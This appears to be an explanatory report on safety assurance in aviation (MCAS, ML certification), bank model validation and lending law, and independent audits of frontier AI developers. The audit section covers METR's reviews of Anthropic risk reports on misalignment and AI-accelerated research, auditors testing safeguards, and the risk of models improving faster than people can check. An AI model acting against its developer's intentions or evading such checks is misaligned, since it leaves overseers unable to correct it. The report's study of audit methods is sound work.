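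Delegation made the problem easier to miss. The FAA had gradually handed most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, including responsibility for MCAS. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA, 39% reported undue pressure from managers. They might have known the aircraft better than any outsider, but their employer could penalize them for objecting.

Judging the MAX by its outcomes failed too. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did.

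The aircraft returned to US service after 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, made it illegal to interfere with employees doing checks for the FAA, and gave the agency more control over who does them. The law addresses hidden information and pressure on employees, but it does less about a wrong assumption that everyone shares. Exposing one requires tests with ordinary pilots and realistic alarms.

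### Certifying machine learning

With machine learning, nobody writes the detailed logic, and no single weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. Testing the code also becomes almost useless, because every input passes through much the same multiplications and additions. A handful of inputs can exercise all the code without showing how the network will respond to other inputs.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) accepts that existing software guidance is inadequate for AI. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA can assess a learned system before each release, as it does with other software. It treats learning systems as a research problem because nobody could assess every version. The agency plans to start with functions whose failure would do little harm and move to those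 with more serious risks as it gains experience. It also wants people to stop describing AI as a copilot, since that blurs the designer's responsibility for what the system does.

Manufacturers and regulators have worked since 2019 on a joint standard, which the US body SAE calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and developers cannot use it for anything above Level C. The standard treats the model and the data processing around it as one unit and sets requirements for performance and data quality.

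For these systems, the draft returns aviation to measuring results, because it defines safety largely by how well a model performs and how much error is acceptable. The limit to Level C makes this feasible. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, by the same formula as the triage test. A hundred simulators could run those hours in about four months, but the simulations would have to resemble real flights closely. At Level A, the same approach would again face the problem Butler and Finelli described.

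In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed broader rules, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA and its research partners have turned the V into a W by adding steps for preparing the data, training the model and checking what it has learned.

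EASA also asks whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, which Boeing misjudged for MCAS. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It expects less of tools whose output someone fully and independently checks, but a pilot in an emergency does not have time for such a check.

None of this work was complete in early December 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to publish its responses to comments on the November proposal. A second proposal, which will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. In June, EASA also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on systems that may operate with no person present. Consultation on the draft closed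 in August.

The joint standard has been delayed repeatedly. In 2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish it that December, but the committee later moved the target to June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The FAA had planned a policy statement for the end of 2024 asking applicants to disclose their use of AI, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. In late September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

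### What AI services could borrow

Aviation bases the amount of checking on the worst effect a failure could have, and AI services could do the same. But a regulator would have to apply this rule to each use, because the same language model can draft a hospital's newsletter or sort its emergency patients. For a similar reason, aviation certifies aircraft instead of separate pieces of software.

Process approvals could also carry over from one product to the next. FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a circular on software assurance, lets companies reuse older development processes only if the processes have no known deficiencies and the company has used them for certified software of at least the same level. This rule is narrower than the FDA's attempt to certify whole companies, and easier to defend. Under a similar rule, a developer with a good record in appointment booking would get no credit for it when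 building a triage tool.

Confidential reporting would suit AI companies and hospitals well if a body with no power to punish collected the reports and regulators promised not to penalise honest mistakes. It could supplement legal duties to report AI incidents, which apply to companies and so do little to help employees who fear their employer. But a nurse who sends a patient home on a tool's advice may never hear that the patient died, while pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain.

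Mandatory fixes should be easier for AI than for aircraft, since the provider of an online service can change or withdraw a model for every customer at once. Knowing when to act is still difficult. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after a crash, even though it knew of a fault and had an estimate of future deaths.

Detailed standards like DO-178C would transfer least well to AI. The previous version lasted almost 20 years, which was tolerable because new generations of aircraft arrive only every decade or two. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a standard that took seven years to write would cover products no longer on sale. Aviation regulators also deal with a few large manufacturers that make similar products, and the FAA still missed what Boeing had changed in MCAS. An AI regulator would face thousands of deployers with far less experience of safety work.

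The hospital can apply the lesson of MCAS without waiting for a standard. If the triage vendor claims that nurses will catch the tool's mistakes, the hospital should test that claim with its own nurses during a simulated rush, with alarms sounding and some patients' records missing.

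## How finance validates and supervises models

Banks get feedback on their models much faster than aircraft makers do. A trading desk knows every evening how much it made or lost, and a card company learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent. Supervisors could therefore judge many bank models by their results. They do so for models that forecast trading losses, using a fixed penalty, but for most other models they look mainly at how the bank builds, checks and uses them.

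### How a bank keeps track of its models

A large bank may run hundreds of models to approve loans, set prices and decide how much capital to hold. In 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on managing these models, known as SR 11-7. It covers "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

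A bank with a model that forecasts which borrowers will default first enters it in an inventory. According to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the inventory should also list models under development and those recently retired. An inventory helps the bank notice when several models share a weakness. For example, if three models rely on the same forecast of house prices, all three may fail in the same month.

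Next, the bank has the model validated by people who did not build it and have no stake in the verdict. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divides their work into three parts. They check whether the design makes sense and whether the data represent the bank's own customers. They monitor the model in use, partly to make sure nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare its forecasts with what happened.

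Suppose the model forecasts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. If borrowers default independently, the bank should see about 200 defaults, and more than about 230 would be suspicious. But a recession hurts many borrowers at once, so a count of 260 could result from a bad model or a recession. Mortgages last for decades, so validators also watch early signs such as missed payments in the first few months.

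A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with repayments only for the people it lent to. However long it waits, it won't learn how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects good customers can therefore look excellent when judged on the loans the bank made.

Overrides give the bank some information about such mistakes. If loan officers often overrule the model and their decisions turn out better than its forecasts, this is a sign under the OCC guidance that the model needs revision. A hospital could likewise learn about its triage tool by following the patients whose urgency level a nurse changed.

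SR 11-7 centers on "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. The guidance suggests judging their influence by cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or restrict its use. It also warns that a model's users are poor critics of it, because they seldom object to results that help them.

### What changed in April 2026

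On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but is much less prescriptive.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervise, with less expected of small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
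| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to data to produce estimates | Only complex ones; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules are out, as are generative and agentic AI |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in development or use | Rigour matters more than where the validators sit, though challengers still need enough independence |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model |
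| Use before validation | If validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data, with extra controls | Also if the business need is urgent, with extra controls |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |

The biggest change is that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with SR 26-2. SR 11-7 was not law either, but it told all banks to bring their policies into line with "supervisory expectations". Under SR 26-2, examiners can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated an important model must therefore show that the omission breaks a law or endangers the bank, which is much harder than pointing to a missed annual review.

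The agencies say they drew on 15 years of supervision and on industry comments, and wanted banks to match their effort to the risk. There is a reasonable case for this at small banks. A bank with four simple models gains little from fully validating each one every year, and annual reviews of trivial models can become the kind of ritual that Power described. The case is weaker for large banks, whose failures cost other people money. Large banks now have more freedom to decide how much checking is enough, and their business side will usually want less of it.

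### Why the guidance leaves out generative AI

SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. A footnote excludes generative and agentic models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats this reason without elaborating. Banks are to use their existing risk management to decide what controls the excluded models need.

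Novelty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, which would soon be out of date, but a poorer reason to withhold broad, non-binding principles. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise customers surely needs to know the chatbot's purpose, test it and monitor its performance. A better reason to withhold them may be that the definition of a model covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates". Validators can compare a forecast default rate with the actual one, but they have no equally simple comparison for a paragraph of advice.

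The agencies also planned to ask banks about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that regulators were trying to learn how banks were coping with fast-changing systems such as Anthropic's Mythos. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, acted first. In September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

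The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a federal counterpart on 4 November. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" as the new official name for artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) lists 16 areas for examiners to consider, including permitted uses, human control, testing and recovery from failures.

The main principle of the OCC framework is that controls should grow with the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft memos. Aviation sets its software levels in much the same way, but it attaches a fixed number of objectives to each level, which the OCC framework does not do. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the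 framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

Supervisors are much stricter about models of trading losses, which produce a figure called value at risk. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level forecasts losing more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. The bank uses such figures to calculate how much capital it must hold, so a model that understates risk saves it money.

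In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, attached a penalty to wrong forecasts. Each day the bank compares its actual result with the forecast limit. After 250 trading days, or about a year, it counts the days on which it lost more than the limit. If the model is right, the average count is 250 × 0.01, or 2.5. Chance moves the count up and down, and if the days are independent, the probability of exactly k such days is

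P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the terms from 0 to 4 gives 89%, so even a correct model exceeds its limit five or more times in about 11% of years. Replacing 0.01 with 0.02 gives the results for a model that claims to be 99% accurate but is really only 98% accurate.

| Days over the limit | Zone | Multiplier | Share of years, correct model | Share of years, 98% model |
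|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.02% | 3% |

In the original rules, a bank's capital charge was its average ten-day value at risk times a multiplier of at least 3. If that average was $100 million, a bank needed $300 million of capital in the green zone, $365 million with seven days over the limit, and $400 million in the red zone.

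The zones reflect how strong the evidence is that a model is flawed. A correct model would almost never have ten or more days over the limit, so at that point supervisors presume that the model is flawed and raise the multiplier automatically. In the yellow zone, supervisors can accept that the model is basically sound and that markets moved in a way nobody could have expected, but the bank has to make the case. During the pandemic, the European Union let supervisors disregard days over the limit in 2020 and 2021 if they were not caused by flaws in the model.

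The test is weak, though. Losses exceed the 98% model's limit twice as often as they should, yet the model falls in the green zone in 44% of years. More data would help. Over four years, a rule that flagged models with 16 or more days over the limit would wrongly flag about 5% of correct models and miss about 15% of the 98% ones. But by then the bank would have changed both its model and its investments.

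Even with the penalty, a bank may still gain by understating its risk. If daily losses follow a normal curve, the 98% model's limit is about 12% too low. Averaged over many years, the bank's multiplier would be about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a correct model. Because its limit is lower, the bank would still hold about 4% less capital than it would with a correct model. The supervisor's power to make the bank repair its model, or stop using it, therefore matters more than the penalty.

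The count also doesn't measure how large the losses are or whether they cluster. A bank that narrowly exceeds its limit four times in a year passes, and so does one that loses ten times the limit on four days in the same week. The OCC therefore also asked banks in its 2011 guidance to check for clusters. The Basel Committee has since written a stricter version of the test that applies to each trading desk separately. A desk whose losses exceed the 99% limit on more than 12 days in a year can no longer use its own model to set capital.

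The test has faults, but it fixes the measure, the period and the consequence in advance, and the bank cannot pass by producing better paperwork. It works because trading produces a clear result every day and because the claim being tested, one failure in 100, is far more modest than aviation's.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. It was one of the largest trading losses in history. Other traders called the man behind it the London Whale because his positions were so large. The bank had independent reviewers, written procedures and a formal approval for the model that helped to hide the loss.

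In January 2012 the office's value at risk and the whole bank's both went over their limits. The office was already working on a new model, which its managers expected to give a much lower figure. The bank's model review group approved it at the end of the month. The office's value at risk promptly fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The traders kept adding to their positions, which roughly tripled in the first quarter.

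JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found problems at nearly every stage. The model's developer had never built one of this kind. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the developer had intended, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The reviewers asked for only limited backtesting after the developer told them that the office lacked the data for more. They also felt pressure to finish quickly, and they approved the model despite knowing about some of its operational problems.

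SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and the review largely failed its three conditions for effective challenge. The reviewers had too little incentive to hold up a model that the business wanted, did not examine the spreadsheets closely enough, and lacked the influence to require repairs before approval. The users did not complain, since the error worked in their favour. The OCC did not ask questions at the time, although the bank's routine reports mentioned both the breach and the coming change.

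Basel's count of bad days would have been too slow to catch the error. JPMorgan dropped the new model on 10 May, after about 70 trading days. Over that period, losses would have exceeded even a correct model's limit less than once on average. A total for the whole bank can also hide losses at one office. In this case the results were wrong too, because the traders had reported values for their positions that hid part of their losses, and JPMorgan later cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million. Backtesting therefore needs someone other than the trader to calculate the trader's losses.

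A correct model might not have prevented the disaster. US Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly raised the limits or ignored them. But the case does show that a signed approval is weak evidence when the signers are in a hurry to say yes. Under SR 26-2, an "urgent business need" can now justify using a model before anyone has validated it. The guidance sensibly calls for extra controls in such cases, but JPMorgan's managers would certainly have claimed an urgent need.

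### Reasons for one applicant, results for a group

Lending law uses evidence about both outcomes and process to protect customers. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons for the refusal, or tell them that they may ask for those reasons. A lender can't meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant's score was too low.

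Under official comments on the regulation, a lender may identify its reasons for refusing an applicant by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, then reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant scores 25 points for debt relative to income, where those who just passed average 50, and 40 points for payment history, where they average 55. The lender would give high debt as the first reason and missed payments as the second. In a machine-learning model, the factors interact, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

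This duty concerns a lender's process for one applicant. The applicant can respond to the letter by correcting a mistake in the file or paying off some debt. But one letter can't show how the lender treats women or Black applicants in general, even if every reason in it is true.

Regulators and courts used the "effects test", also called disparate impact, for practices that looked neutral but hurt one group much more than another, whether or not the lender meant to discriminate. If a lender approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7, it had to show that its model met a legitimate business need. Even if it did, it could lose if another model would have met that need about as well with a smaller gap.

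The difficulty is in deciding what counts as "about as well." When an independent monitor finished examining the online lender Upstart in 2024, the two sides had not agreed on how much accuracy, if any, a lender should give up for a fairer model. The measurements are also uncertain, because Regulation B mostly forbids lenders to ask applicants their race outside mortgages, so testers usually estimate it from surnames and addresses.

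Regulation B has not included the effects test since 21 July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, now holds that the act forbids only intentional discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule's other two changes narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Applicants who are refused credit are still entitled to the reasons for the refusal.

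Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The first, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of practice by Congress, regulators and courts. The alliance's fellow plaintiffs include two firms that test lending models for unequal results and so also have a commercial interest. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects appeals and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau, because the act lacks the wording that usually supports a test based on unequal results. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

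However the courts read the act, looking for intent works poorly for machine learning. A developer can train a model on thousands of variables without considering race, and the model can still pick up combinations that stand in for it, so there would be no evidence of intent to find. The old test looked at the approvals themselves, but it also exposed lenders to claims over gaps they had not intended and might not know how to close.

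Some states still look at the results of lending models. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal results and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. National lenders may therefore keep testing for unequal results even though federal regulators no longer ask them to.

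### Britain asks about customers, Canada about models

The Consumer Duty of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes" for retail customers. It took effect in July 2023 for products on sale. The outcomes concern product design, fair value, whether customers understand what they are buying, and customer support. Firms must collect evidence on these outcomes and check whether some groups of customers fare worse than others, and their boards must review the findings every year.

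Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to help people who have fallen behind on a loan. Under the Duty, the bank should find out whether those people end up with payments they can afford, and whether people with poor English or a mental illness do worse with the chatbot than with a member of staff. But the FCA sets no figure for a good outcome, so the Duty is much less definite than Basel's count of days. Supervisors may therefore end up judging processes instead, as Reed and colleagues found.

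The FCA has chosen to offer AI Live Testing rather than write separate rules for AI. In this scheme, firms try out systems on real customers in controlled conditions, with help from the regulator and a technical partner. The first group, which started in late 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The scheme gives the FCA evidence from actual use, which laboratory tests cannot supply, before a system reaches everyone. Its weakness is that firms volunteer, as they did for the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, so the FCA will learn most about companies it has little reason to worry about.

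Canada has stayed closer to the American approach of 2011 and extended it. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers and trust companies. It requires an inventory, a risk rating for each model, independent review, monitoring and a plan for retiring models. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative systems. A bank that uses the same chatbot in Toronto and New York will then have to manage it as a model in Canada, but the main US guidance on models will not apply to it. Neither country's guidance limits how often the chatbot may be wrong.

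## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

A bank supervisor can read a bank's confidential records and question the people who built its models. Outsiders can rarely do this at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. That began to change in 2026. Illinois became the first US state to require yearly audits of the largest developers, and Anthropic let outside evaluators see some of its most sensitive research data.

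### What published material leaves out

Frontier developers already publish a lot about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The argument is structured much like an assurance case, with eight claims, two of which have sub-claims. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this is no substitute for review by an outside auditor. Readers can follow the reasoning, but they can't rerun the tests or see any that Anthropic left out.

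Suppose a developer reports that a new model refused 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. A reader would want to know who wrote the requests, how hard they tried to get the model to comply, and whether other tests went worse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that published information rarely answers such questions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A company may also use a model internally long before the public hears of it.

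A review of an earlier Anthropic report shows how an auditor can find flaws in a developer's reasoning. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the argument using some confidential material (METR, 2026). It found that the survey was too small and poorly framed to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

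METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Someone who checked only whether the report's conclusion was right would have missed the faults in its reasoning, which could lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

Developers can't realistically publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An auditor can read this material in confidence and publish a conclusion. Readers then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor sees enough and has less reason than the company to be lenient.

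### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The evaluation matters because a company can describe a poor practice truthfully. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they could gain work if others adopt the proposal.

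For each of the four kinds of risk named in the paper, an auditor would have to examine both the model and the company.

| Risk | Examining the model | Examining the company |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks | Try to get past the safeguards | Check how quickly staff find and block abusive accounts |
| Unintended behaviour | Look for errors and harmful actions in realistic tasks | Find out who can stop a release, and when they last did |
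| Theft of models or user data | Test whether the model reveals private data | Check who can copy the model, and read the access logs |
| Social harms, such as addiction to AI | Simulate long conversations with a vulnerable user | Read the company's own research on heavy users and see what it changed |

Auditors get mostly proxies for outcomes from testing the model, and evidence about process from examining the company. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits must cover the whole company because a model can do harm even if no customer ever uses it. For example, thieves could steal an unreleased model, and tests of the public product would not detect that risk.

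The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much auditors have to trust what the company tells them.

| Level | What the auditor can judge | Reliance on the company's word | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company | Less, thanks to more confidential information | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
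| AAL-3 | All the relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff, and data on how the company allocates computing power. Suppose a company claims to use a fifth of its computing power for safety research. At the lowest level, an auditor might see only a summary prepared by the company. A deeper audit would compare the original usage records with what researchers said in interviews. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to confirm that the records were genuine and that the company had no other data centres, perhaps by measuring the hardware independently. This helps explain why the paper treats the highest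 levels as a research problem.

The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a brief check as a full audit. But they describe only how sure an auditor can be. A company could do very badly in an AAL-2 audit, so a customer who sees just "AAL-2" on a website learns almost nothing about how safe the company is.

An audit also goes out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as governance, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. To protect secrets, a company might show some documents only to a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have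 to trust that system.

### What the US rules and pledges require

Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, which also regulate frontier developers, do not require audits.

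Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's framework provisions. Skadden describes a wider audit of compliance with the act and of the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to an examination of model risks and mitigations. On the narrowest reading, an auditor might never check whether the company reported incidents on time.

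On any of these readings, the audit is mostly about process. The developer writes its own framework, which has to cover risk assessment, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company, among other things. If the framework commits the developer to testing before each release whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, the auditor can check that the test took place and that someone considered the result. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied", which presumably leaves room for small lapses. Two companies could both pass such an audit while accepting very different risks, a weakness it shares with ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

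Illinois tells developers to find a competent auditor, but under SB 813, which California's legislature passed in late August, the state would decide which auditors are competent. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the bill requires a state agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, organisations that can test frontier models.

The White House accord of 29 September is looser. Anthropic, a signatory, says companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge with a ten-day test of one model or a year-long examination of everything it does.

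| Rule or pledge | Process or outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly process | The auditor compares what the developer did with its framework and the law |
| California SB 813 | Both | The state assesses the testers (process), who then test models (a proxy for outcomes) |
| White House accord | Process | Companies promise to involve outsiders, without promising any result |

None of the three sets a limit on harm, such as a maximum number of serious incidents. This is reasonable because the worst harms lawmakers fear have not happened, and nobody could count them in a yearly audit. But it means a developer could satisfy all three and still have a dangerous model.

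### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as being met when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models improve, compared with the rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The concern is that each model could help build the next one faster than people can check it.

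The public version of the August report acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR could also read, put the central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely to be too high than too low, but also described a true figure above two as plausible. From the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

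The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have led readers to think Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold, when the company thought it might already have passed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then.

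METR also measured the speed-up in Anthropic's model development itself, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included data on several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered them, so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements.

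The team mostly concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

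Readers who saw only these figures could reasonably doubt the conclusion. METR had more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

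The reason is fair and concerns safety as well as profit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was investigating. But it also applies to the evidence that a sceptic would most want to see. METR's agreement with Anthropic dealt with this about as well as it could. It allowed METR to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

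Earlier reviews had given METR less access and Anthropic more control. For a pre-release check of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. All of these count as independent reviews by METR, so readers need to check the terms of each one before deciding how much weight to give it.

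### Who is fit to audit, and who pays

People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them could usually work for the companies that build them. METR disclosed that a member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure was the right response, but an evaluator who hopes for an offer still has a reason to be agreeable. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Because so few people are qualified, long periods could leave too few auditors, so the rule might have to apply only to the company that the person had audited.

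The Illinois law requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI, but someone has to judge whether they do. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme overseen by an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California's bill would have a state agency certify auditors directly. Britain's consortium, with its voluntary code, is quicker and cheaper but gives nobody the power to exclude a bad auditor.

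Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts an assumption that all three approaches share, that people know what a good audit looks like. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra thinks the field first needs investigators who form hypotheses, collect evidence and publish it, as scientists do. This is a strong objection to detailed standards for judging misalignment, but a much weaker one to standards for information security or record-keeping, where auditors already know how to check who can copy a file or whether someone approved a release.

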